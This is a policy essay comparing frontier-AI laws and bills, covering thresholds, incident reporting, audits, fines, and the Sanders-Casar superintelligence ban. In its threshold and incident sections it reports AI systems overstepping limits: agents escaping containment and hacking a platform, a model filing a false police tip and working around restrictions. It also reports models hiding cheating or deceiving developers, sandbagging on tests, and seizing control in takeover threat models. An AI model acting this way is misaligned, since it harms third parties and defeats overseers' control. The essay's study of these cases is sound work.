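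The amount of computation that a cost threshold represents changes with prices. Suppose a rented chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour. At that price, $100 million rents 50 million chip-hours, enough for 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is between the European and Californian thresholds. If the rental price halves, the same money buys 1.44 × 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold rises above California's without legislators voting to change it. The bill doesn't specify whether to use current prices or those at the time of training.

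The revenue condition could delay coverage. A model released in January 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so on a literal reading its operator might not have to comply until January 2028, when a newer model might already have replaced it. A court could count revenue from all the company's covered systems, but that would reduce the delay only for established companies.

SB 53 uses revenue to sort developers rather than models. Anyone who trains a frontier model has some duties. Developers have more if they are "large", meaning that they and their affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. ArcaMax reported that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, uses the same figure.

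For preventing a takeover, a developer's spending is a better measure than its revenue, because a start-up could raise billions from investors, train a frontier model and automate AI research before selling anything. SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model above 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

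### Ability, and defining superintelligence for a court

A threshold based on a system's abilities comes closest to what lawmakers fear, but it is also the hardest to write. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar chose one for their bill to ban superintelligence. Their summary from early September 2026, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Later that month, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported a definition covering systems that exceed human cognitive ability but not those that only match it. Both versions also include systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

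Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that "superintelligence" generally means something beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would equal human reasoning. A ban on systems that "match" people would therefore be much broader than a ban on superintelligence alone, because it would start at AGI.

Others use "superintelligence" differently. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a Senate bill whose definition of the term refers to AI that can operate autonomously for long periods. President Trump said in September that he would call AI in general "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it "sound fake". Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI Superintelligence* reasonably calls the term nebulous.

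A judge would need to know whether to compare the system with an average adult or with the best expert in each field, and how many tasks make a "broad range". If a system beat most specialists at mathematics, law and programming but failed visual puzzles that a child can solve, expert witnesses could disagree about whether it was superintelligent, and the wording would support either answer.

Such doubts matter most in criminal cases, and Cappelletti reports that the bill's penalties reach 20 years in prison. American courts refuse to enforce criminal laws so vague that ordinary people can't tell what they forbid. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law because judges had no reliable way to estimate how much risk a type of crime posed. A jury deciding whether a model could disempower humanity would face a similar problem. Developers also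 can't be sure what a model can do until they have trained it, and by then they would already have broken a ban on development.

Sanders and Casar's bill sets a second, earlier limit by also banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call reports that these would include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify its own functions. Developers can test for these abilities more easily than for superintelligence.

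Read literally, however, the list covers a great deal. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that more than a thousand of its agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents also tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), so existing systems can arguably deceive humans. The criterion of helping with weapons is just as broad, since even a chemistry textbook provides some help. SB 53 narrows it by counting only "expert-level assistance" and excluding information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form.

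Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems, so he presumably intends a narrower reading. The bill would create a federal department, advised by a scientific board, and the department could adopt that reading in its rules.

Drink-driving law offers a precedent for such rules. Legislatures couldn't define drunkenness exactly, so they set a blood-alcohol limit that police can measure, and kept a general offence that covers impaired drivers below it. An AI law could set its limit as a test score. AI Safety Newsletter's *New AGI Definition and Senate Bill Would Establish Liability for AI Harms* describes a framework from Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and others for measuring the gap between current AI and human-level cognition. But a developer could train a model to score just below the limit, and a capable model might detect that it is being tested and underperform deliberately.

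Courts tolerate vaguer wording when the penalty is a fine, so lawmakers could also enforce the general ban with fines and reserve prison for people who defy a specific written order.

### How the four thresholds compare

| Threshold | Examples | Can a developer know in advance? | Can outsiders check? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Over 10²⁵ FLOP (EU AI Act); over 10²⁶ operations (SB 53) | Yes | Largely, from chips and running time | The same compute buys more ability each year |
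| Cost and revenue | Over $100 million of compute and at least $500 million earned from the system (AI Kill Switch Act) | Cost roughly, revenue not before release | Yes, from prices and accounts | Misses unreleased models and perhaps new ones |
| Type of developer | Over $500 million in total revenue (SB 53); over $1 billion in research spending (SB 27) | Yes | Yes, from accounts | Misses small developers with capable models |
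| Ability | Precursor characteristics (Sanders-Casar bill) | No | Only by testing | Hard to define and measure |

Compute and developer type do best on California's checklist and are good for deciding which companies a regulator should watch, but neither measures how dangerous a model is. A model's abilities matter more for deciding what those companies may do, because a ban based only on compute would stop large harmless models and allow small dangerous ones. A law can use compute or spending to select companies and then have their models tested.

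The EU's law already works partly in this way. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its provider can contest this. Under Article 52 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the provider must show that the model's specific characteristics keep it from posing such a risk. The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

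### How a fixed line goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the amount needed falls threefold each year. An ability that took 10²⁶ operations then takes about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year, and after two years

10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵.

A new model with that ability would be outside SB 53 almost immediately, and outside the EU's presumption after about two years and five weeks. The EU timing depends heavily on how fast the requirement falls. The requirement would take more than three years to reach the EU's threshold if it only halved each year, but one year if it fell tenfold annually.

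Meanwhile, more developers can afford to build models that exceed the threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU's 2023 threshold within months, and that many of them would be far from the frontier by then.

Because of these two trends, the EU would have to lower its threshold to keep covering models with a particular ability, but raise it to cover only the leading models. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

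Whether regulators should raise or lower the threshold depends on the danger. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous even after better models appear, which is a reason to lower the threshold. A takeover seems more likely to start with one of the most capable systems of its time, because defenders will have had longer to study older ones. For that risk, it makes sense to raise the threshold as the leading models improve, as long as the law still covers those models.

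### What the thresholds miss

Developers can get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies at once, but training compute doesn't measure either. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If 1,000 copies of the model in the earlier example each produced a million tokens, they would use 8 × 10²⁰ operations, about 0.002% of the compute used to train it. Adding this to the training total would make no practical difference.

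A law could instead define what it covers by the capacity of the hardware. One bill in an earlier U.S. Congress used a threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second to define which data centres it covered, and lawmakers could apply a similar threshold to computers that run models as well as those that train them. According to Lifland and colleagues, SB 27's limits on research compute would include running AI agents.

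Distillation creates a different gap, because a developer can use a large model's answers to train a smaller one that picks up much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. A distilled model with 3 × 10¹⁰ parameters and 10¹³ training tokens would take 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, less than a fifth of the EU's threshold. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists distillation, efficiency gains and reinforcement learning among the things that undermine compute thresholds, and discusses regulating developers as an alternative.

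The EU's remedy is its power to designate individual models. Springlex's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists criteria that include a model's size, the quality of its training data and the estimated cost of training. Officials could therefore designate a distilled model, but only after noticing it. California's legislators chose to wait. They acknowledge in SB 53's opening findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation. For now, the law encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents involving less powerful models.

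SB 53 covers internal deployment. A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training a frontier model, and large developers must assess the risks of using such models internally. The AI Kill Switch Act is much weaker here, because it covers only systems that an operator offers to third parties. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began during an internal test of an unreleased model, and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing.

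A lawyer could argue that this exclusion ended when the agents escaped, because the bill's main example of such testing is red-teaming, which it defines as taking place in a controlled environment. The drafters could settle this by making the bill cover unreleased models and any incident that affects computers outside the test.

Open-weight models are the hardest to cover, because there may be no company left to regulate. Under SB 53, publishing a frontier model's parameters counts as deploying it, so the developer has to publish a report on the model by the time it releases them. Someone who downloads the model and retrains it with little compute doesn't become a frontier developer, because that status depends on how much compute the person has used or intends to use. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the homeland security secretary to consider how developers release their models' parameters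 when updating the act's coverage, which could bring more publishers of open-weight models under the law.

### Who can move the line

Drafters usually address these problems by including a power to update the threshold. The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without a new law, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with technology. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note made a review of the threshold a priority for 2026 but gave low priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria. In late July 2026 the threshold was still 10²⁵, although EU governments and outside experts had asked for a change.

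California gives its officials less power. From January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's main definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. The AI Kill Switch Act would go furthest. It would require the homeland security secretary to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The secretary could use this power to cover unreleased models, but could not change the definition of an incident, which excludes testing.

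A yearly deadline is the strongest protection against an obsolete threshold, but officials could also use it to weaken the law. A secretary who opposed regulation could raise the threshold until the law covered nobody, and Cappelletti reports that Trump has resisted calls for more government oversight. Legislators could guard against this by letting officials add systems by rule but requiring Congress to vote before any are removed. Some harmless models would then stay covered for too long, but with a revenue threshold of $500 million, the companies affected could generally afford to comply.

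## Making developers report risks and incidents

Governments that have passed laws on frontier AI have mostly required developers to disclose what they are doing, without restricting what they build. California did so first with SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act puts similar duties on the makers of powerful general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how to meet them. In Congress, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026, but by September it had got no further than two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

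The American laws largely require what leading companies were already doing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*, and this overlap with industry practice probably helps explain why.

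### Safety frameworks and risk assessments

SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, a document explaining how they will look for catastrophic risks and what they will do if they find one. The law leaves most of the content to the developers. Suppose a company promises to test whether each new model can copy itself to other computers, and to hold back any model that succeeds in more than half of its attempts. The company breaks the law if it releases a model that succeeds 60% of the time. If it had set its limit at 90%, the same release would have been legal.

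The FRONTIER Act would narrow this freedom. A new under secretary at the Commerce Department would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The EU's AI Act already requires more than the state laws do, because providers of the most powerful models must reduce the serious risks they find as well as describe them.

Developers also have to assess the risk of losing control of their models. The American laws count loss of control as a catastrophic risk only if it causes enough harm. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers a model "evading control of such developer or a user of such model" in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. California uses nearly the same test. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) summarises the Illinois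 version as a model "escaping its developer's control" and contributing to mass casualties or property damage. These tests would easily cover a sudden takeover, but not a gradual one that involved no single incident on that scale.

The EU's Code of Practice lists loss of control among four risks that signatories must always assess, and describes it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Code has no casualty figure, and its description is closer to what researchers fear, because people could lose this ability long before anyone was hurt.

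California also requires large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The FRONTIER Act would create the same duty at the federal level. These confidential summaries may be more useful for preventing a takeover than the public frameworks, because automated AI research would begin inside the company. But with quarterly reporting, a company could train a model and put it to work before the next summary was due.

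### What counts as an incident

SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident", which DLA Piper (2025) quotes in full. One is theft of or tampering with a model's weights (its trained parameters) that leads to death or injury. Another is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". A third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to bring it out.

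| Law | What counts as an incident | Deadline | Maximum fine | Start | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Loss of control or stolen weights, if someone is hurt; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Much as in California | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 | State attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
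| Illinois SB 315 | Close to California's | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | State attorney general |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; under the Code, serious security breaches | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | European Commission |
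| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Any loss of control; any unauthorised access to weights; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | 72 hours after a reasonable belief; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation per day | Not yet law | US attorney general and participating state attorneys general |

New York's wording is close to California's. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* describes it as "loss of model control resulting in death or bodily injury". Illinois lawmakers drew heavily on both states' laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

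The requirement that someone be hurt is the main weakness of these definitions for preventing a takeover. If a model copied itself to rented computers and spent three weeks earning money to pay for more, nobody would have been injured, so the developer could argue that no reportable loss of control had occurred. The rule on deception might still apply, but the company could dispute whether the catastrophic risk had "materially" increased. Developers also often find deception in tests designed to look for it, so much of the early evidence would fall under the exception.

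The FRONTIER Act removes the injury requirement and says only "Loss of control of such model". *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm. The bill does not define loss of control. The term could cover only a model that nobody can direct or stop, or it could cover every time a model exceeded its instructions, which could produce thousands of trivial reports. Regulators could take years to choose between these readings. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of what companies must report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

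The deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred, so a company that investigated for a month before reaching a conclusion could argue that it was still on time. Under the FRONTIER Act, the deadline would start running once a developer had learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, which leaves less room for delay.

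A report can be short. New York asks for the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. In California, the public cannot request these reports under public records laws, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains. The state's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymous yearly summaries from 2027. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may have to leave out a lot of detail to keep a company's identity secret.

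### Protecting whistleblowers

Employees know about incidents that their company hides from regulators. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage risk if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the complaint to anyone who uses it. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue. Once they produce some initial evidence, the company must prove it did not retaliate, and it pays their legal fees if it loses, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations*.

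An engineer outside the risk team who discovers a cover-up has less protection. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report illegal conduct, but much of what worries people about frontier AI is legal. Someone who believed that a lawful training run was likely to produce an uncontrollable model would most need the special protection but might not have it.

Illinois protects whistleblowers too. New York dropped both whistleblower protection and outside audits from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The FRONTIER Act also appears to lack whistleblower protection, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists none. That omission is strange in a bill that would otherwise collect more information than any of the state laws, and it would be easy to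 fix.

### Submitting to audit

Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits, and the frameworks they will check, become compulsory in January 2028, a year after the law takes effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). In the EU, companies that sign the Code of Practice agree to independent external evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not signed when *Frontier AI Auditing* was published in January 2026.

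The Illinois auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass every year. For example, if a developer had promised only to test for dangerous abilities before a public release, the auditor would have no reason to fault it for running an untested model internally for six months.

The FRONTIER Act would require this kind of audit from large developers, and a second, stricter one from those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. At least every six months, an organisation licensed by the government would judge whether these largest developers' safeguards were good enough, examining internal use as well as public products. A model's expected benefits would have to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model had a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, for example,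 the expected damage would be $10 billion, and the auditor would have to decide whether the benefits exceeded that. This calculation is close to meaningless for a takeover, because nobody agrees on the probability or on what permanent human control is worth.

Auditors also need to be free to report bad findings. At present, outside evaluators depend on developers for access to future models, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that they may feel pressure to soften their conclusions. The same conflict has contributed to well-known failures by accountants and credit-rating agencies. The FRONTIER Act would partly address it by barring auditors from having a financial interest in the developer or being paid according to what they find. The licensed organisations would send their reports to the government and the company at the same time. They could also lose their licences if models they had assessed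 turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had identified the fault and the developer had ignored their advice.

The developer would still choose and pay its auditor. A government could make auditors more independent by assigning them itself and charging developers a fee to cover the cost.

### Whether the fines are large enough

New York's heavier duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue. For a company of exactly that size, a $1 million fine is

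$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2% of a year's revenue.

The percentage falls as the company grows, whereas the EU's maximum rises. The next table compares companies of three sizes, assuming a 30-day violation of the FRONTIER Act.

| Annual revenue | One $1 million state fine | EU maximum | FRONTIER Act, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | €15 million, or roughly 3% | $30 million, or 6% |
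| $5 billion | 0.02% | $150 million, or 3% | $30 million, or 0.6% |
| $50 billion | 0.002% | $1.5 billion, or 3% | $30 million, or 0.06% |

A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million, California's maximum penalty per violation, about every ten and a half minutes. State prosecutors could seek more by treating each hidden incident as a separate violation, but the penalties for 20 incidents would total at most $20 million, or 0.04% of that revenue.

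A fine deters a company from hiding an incident only if the expected fine is larger than the gain from staying silent. Suppose that a company has annual revenue of $50 billion, that a new model would raise it by 10%, and that reporting an incident would delay the model by a week. Staying silent would then be worth about $96 million. A single $1 million fine would not deter the company even if it were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum fine of $1.5 billion would, if the chance of being caught and fined that amount were above 6.4% ($96 million ÷ $1.5 billion). If the Commission imposed only a tenth of the maximum, the chance would have to be above 64%.

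Companies have other reasons to comply. A public scandal could cost far more than a state fine, and a false safety report could become evidence in a lawsuit by investors. But fear of lawsuits can also discourage disclosure. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that developers may rationally refuse to reveal their training data, because the penalty for withholding it is smaller than the copyright and privacy claims they could face if they disclosed it. A developer deciding whether to report an escaped model could reason the same way.

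### Testing the laws on Anthropic's false police tip

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked it to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for witnesses. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026).

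The website marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it. Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable".

Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described this and other cases. Claude had also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and had worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some cases involved government websites. The State Department said that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, and that the department had processed none of them (Curi, Caputo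 and Fried, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026). Anthropic said the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact".

No law then in force appears to have required a report of the false tip. SB 53 was in force, but nobody was injured, and the model had misled the police rather than its developer. It is also unclear whether Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was trained with enough compute to count as a frontier model. The EU's rules were in force too, but a tip that went to a spam folder does not count as serious harm. New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect, and because their definitions are similar, they probably would not have required a report either.

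The FRONTIER Act comes closest. If a court treated the tip as a loss of control, the 72 hours would have run from 28 September to 1 October. Anthropic would have a good defence, since it could have stopped the model at any time and had not prohibited use of the form. The server case is a better candidate for a report, because running commands on somebody else's computer is much further from what a developer would normally authorise.

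Even a law that covered the tip would have shortened the delay only slightly. Anthropic took 72 days to notice what the model had done and another nine to tell the police. A 72-hour reporting deadline would have cut those 81 days by six, assuming the regulator told the police at once. California's 15-day deadline would have made no difference, because it would not have expired until 13 October, after Anthropic had already told the police.

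None of the five laws sets a deadline for finding an incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly also delays its duty to report. Lawmakers could require developers to review their agents' activity on the live internet within, say, a week. Anthropic switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked, which suggests that it too saw slow detection as the larger problem.

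OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, also in July 2026, is a harder case. OpenAI's agents had escaped containment, so the FRONTIER Act would almost certainly have required a report within 72 hours. Under SB 53, the breach would not have counted as a loss of control unless someone was hurt. The agents' attempts to hide their cheating might have brought it under the rule on deception, but OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the incident began in a test. SB 53's definition is too narrow for a law meant to catch the early signs of a takeover, because it leaves doubt about whether this incident would be covered.

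The White House responded to Anthropic's disclosure the same day. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, said companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that doing so was "not optional". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare effort by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI companies. The demand applies even when no one is injured, so it would cover another false tip. But Curi and colleagues note that the statement left unclear what would happen to a company that did not report an incident. A future administration could also drop the policy without a vote in Congress.

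### Early evidence on whether companies comply

There is still little official evidence on how well these laws work. California's first summary of incidents is due in 2027, and the laws in New York and Illinois have not taken effect. Outsiders can still read the frameworks that companies have published. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, which suggests the laws had some effect. It also concluded that the frameworks "have weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical limits, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, but anyone can check these complaints against the documents.

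An honest company can also be wrong about its own risks. In its first risk report, in February 2026, Anthropic rated the danger from its models as very low. It later discovered that filters against biological weapons had been off during 133 million conversations with contractors, and raised the rating for that period to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic said the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. More worryingly, the original report had not considered the contractors' platforms, and the company now thinks it is more likely to have missed similar problems elsewhere.

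A regulator who read the February report would have had no reason to ask about those platforms. An auditor with full access might have found the gap, but one who only checked whether the company followed its framework could easily have missed it too.

### Whether disclosure can stop anything

Under SB 53, a company could warn that its next model might escape control and then train it anyway. The law would give California no power to stop the company, as long as it had published an accurate framework, reported every incident on time, and kept its own promises. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and called it "a foundational but limited regulatory regime". The California Legislature conceded much the same in the law's opening findings, writing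 that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

Supporters reply that governments need information before they can regulate well. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the state as starting with structured transparency to build evidence for later rules, without halting the development of a technology that many people consider valuable. This is sensible if officials have time to learn. But some researchers think a dangerous system could arrive within a year or two, in which case officials may have only the first few annual summaries as evidence.

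Stronger powers, such as the power to suspend a model, also depend on disclosure. Officials need to know that the model exists and what it has done, and a court will want evidence before it upholds a suspension order. October's events gave this some support. The White House hardened its position within hours of learning what Anthropic's models had done, and it might have done nothing if the company had kept quiet.

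But a report can prevent harm only if whoever receives it has the authority to act. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed auditor who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model's development or use. In California, an equally alarming report would go to the Office of Emergency Services, which could pass on the warning but could not order the company to stop.

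## Requiring approval in advance, or banning the most dangerous systems

A prior approval law forbids an activity until a public authority permits it, so the company has to show that its product is safe enough. Under a disclosure law like California's, officials have to discover a problem and then look for a legal power to stop it. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed prior approval for advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Both measures would depend on being able to tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

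### How prior approval works for other products

An American drug company has to go to the Food and Drug Administration twice. Before giving a new drug to people, it submits its laboratory results and a plan for the trials, and it may begin them if the agency doesn't object within 30 days. The trials usually grow from a few dozen people to thousands, and then the company applies for permission to sell the drug. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market.

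For a new aircraft, the manufacturer and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agree on the standards the design must meet, and the manufacturer then shows by calculation, ground tests and flights that the design meets them. Nuclear plants need permission earlier. Under the traditional American procedure, a company needs one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. British operators must also keep a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a plant is safe enough for a stated use.

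Applied to AI, the same stages might look like this:

| Stage | Medicine | Nuclear plant | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before work starts | Trial plan | Construction permit | Plan filed before training, with conditions for stopping |
| During the work | Trials of increasing size | Inspections | Tests at fixed points in training |
| Before use | Application to sell | Operating licence | Safety case, then permission for internal use and for release |
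| Afterwards | Reports of side effects | Inspections | Monitoring and incident reports |

The comparison with aircraft makes AI safety look easier to demonstrate than it is. Engineers can calculate the load at which a wing will break, then check the answer by bending a real wing until it does. No equivalent calculation exists for when a model will start to deceive its developer, so a safety case for AI would depend much more on tests.

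*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out arguments that a developer could make: that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards around the model would prevent one, or that the model would behave well even if it had the chance to do harm. Inability is the easiest to show, but developers will no longer be able to argue it once their models are capable enough. They will then have to rely on the safeguards and on the model's good behaviour.

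### From licences to bans

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an influential early case for regulating the most capable models in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They pointed out that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to keep released models from causing harm, and that these models spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, a register to keep regulators informed, and enforcement, which could include requiring a licence to release a model or even to develop one. Companies would assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine it, and keep monitoring it afterwards.

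This assumes that the assessment works. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that it can't work for agents trained by reinforcement learning to pursue a goal over a long period. A capable enough agent would have reason to secure its reward by taking control from the people who could withhold it. A test that gives the agent a real opportunity to do so is dangerous, but without one the agent may recognise the test and behave well until it is over. Cohen and colleagues concluded that governments should ban developers from building such agents and control the resources needed to build them.

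Their conclusion is hard to dispute for an agent that fits the description, but it is less clear which real systems do. Today's leading models learn first from human text and only later from rewards, mostly on tasks much shorter than the plans Cohen and colleagues had in mind. But developers are lengthening those tasks, so the description fits better each year.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines both approaches. Sanders and Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, and it would pause work on advanced AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that advanced AI here means systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of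 Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call. The department would also monitor models at every stage for dangerous abilities, supervise the removal of those abilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence, according to Sanders and Casar's summary. Companies that broke the rules would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Prison terms would run up to 20 years, similar to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

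The sponsors justify the bill partly by pointing to the companies' own promises. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each said they would stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says none has done much to back this up. It also says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had escaped in July.

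The threshold for the pause is low for a bill aimed at the frontier. The bill would stop a company from training a new model with as much compute as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train and which anyone has been able to download since 2024. A higher threshold would exempt most of the industry and still cover the companies closest to superintelligence.

It is also uncertain when the pause would end. A comparable new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, opened a year after Congress created it in July 2010 and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. If the AI department took as long, the pause would last two and a half years. A president could shorten the pause by hiring quickly and adopting weak rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

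### Supporters and opponents

Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the present course would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

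The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards, withheld its endorsement. Its head, Brendan Steinhauser, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". Earlier that month he had called for an enforceable deal between the American and Chinese presidents. Casar said some in the tech industry had also objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

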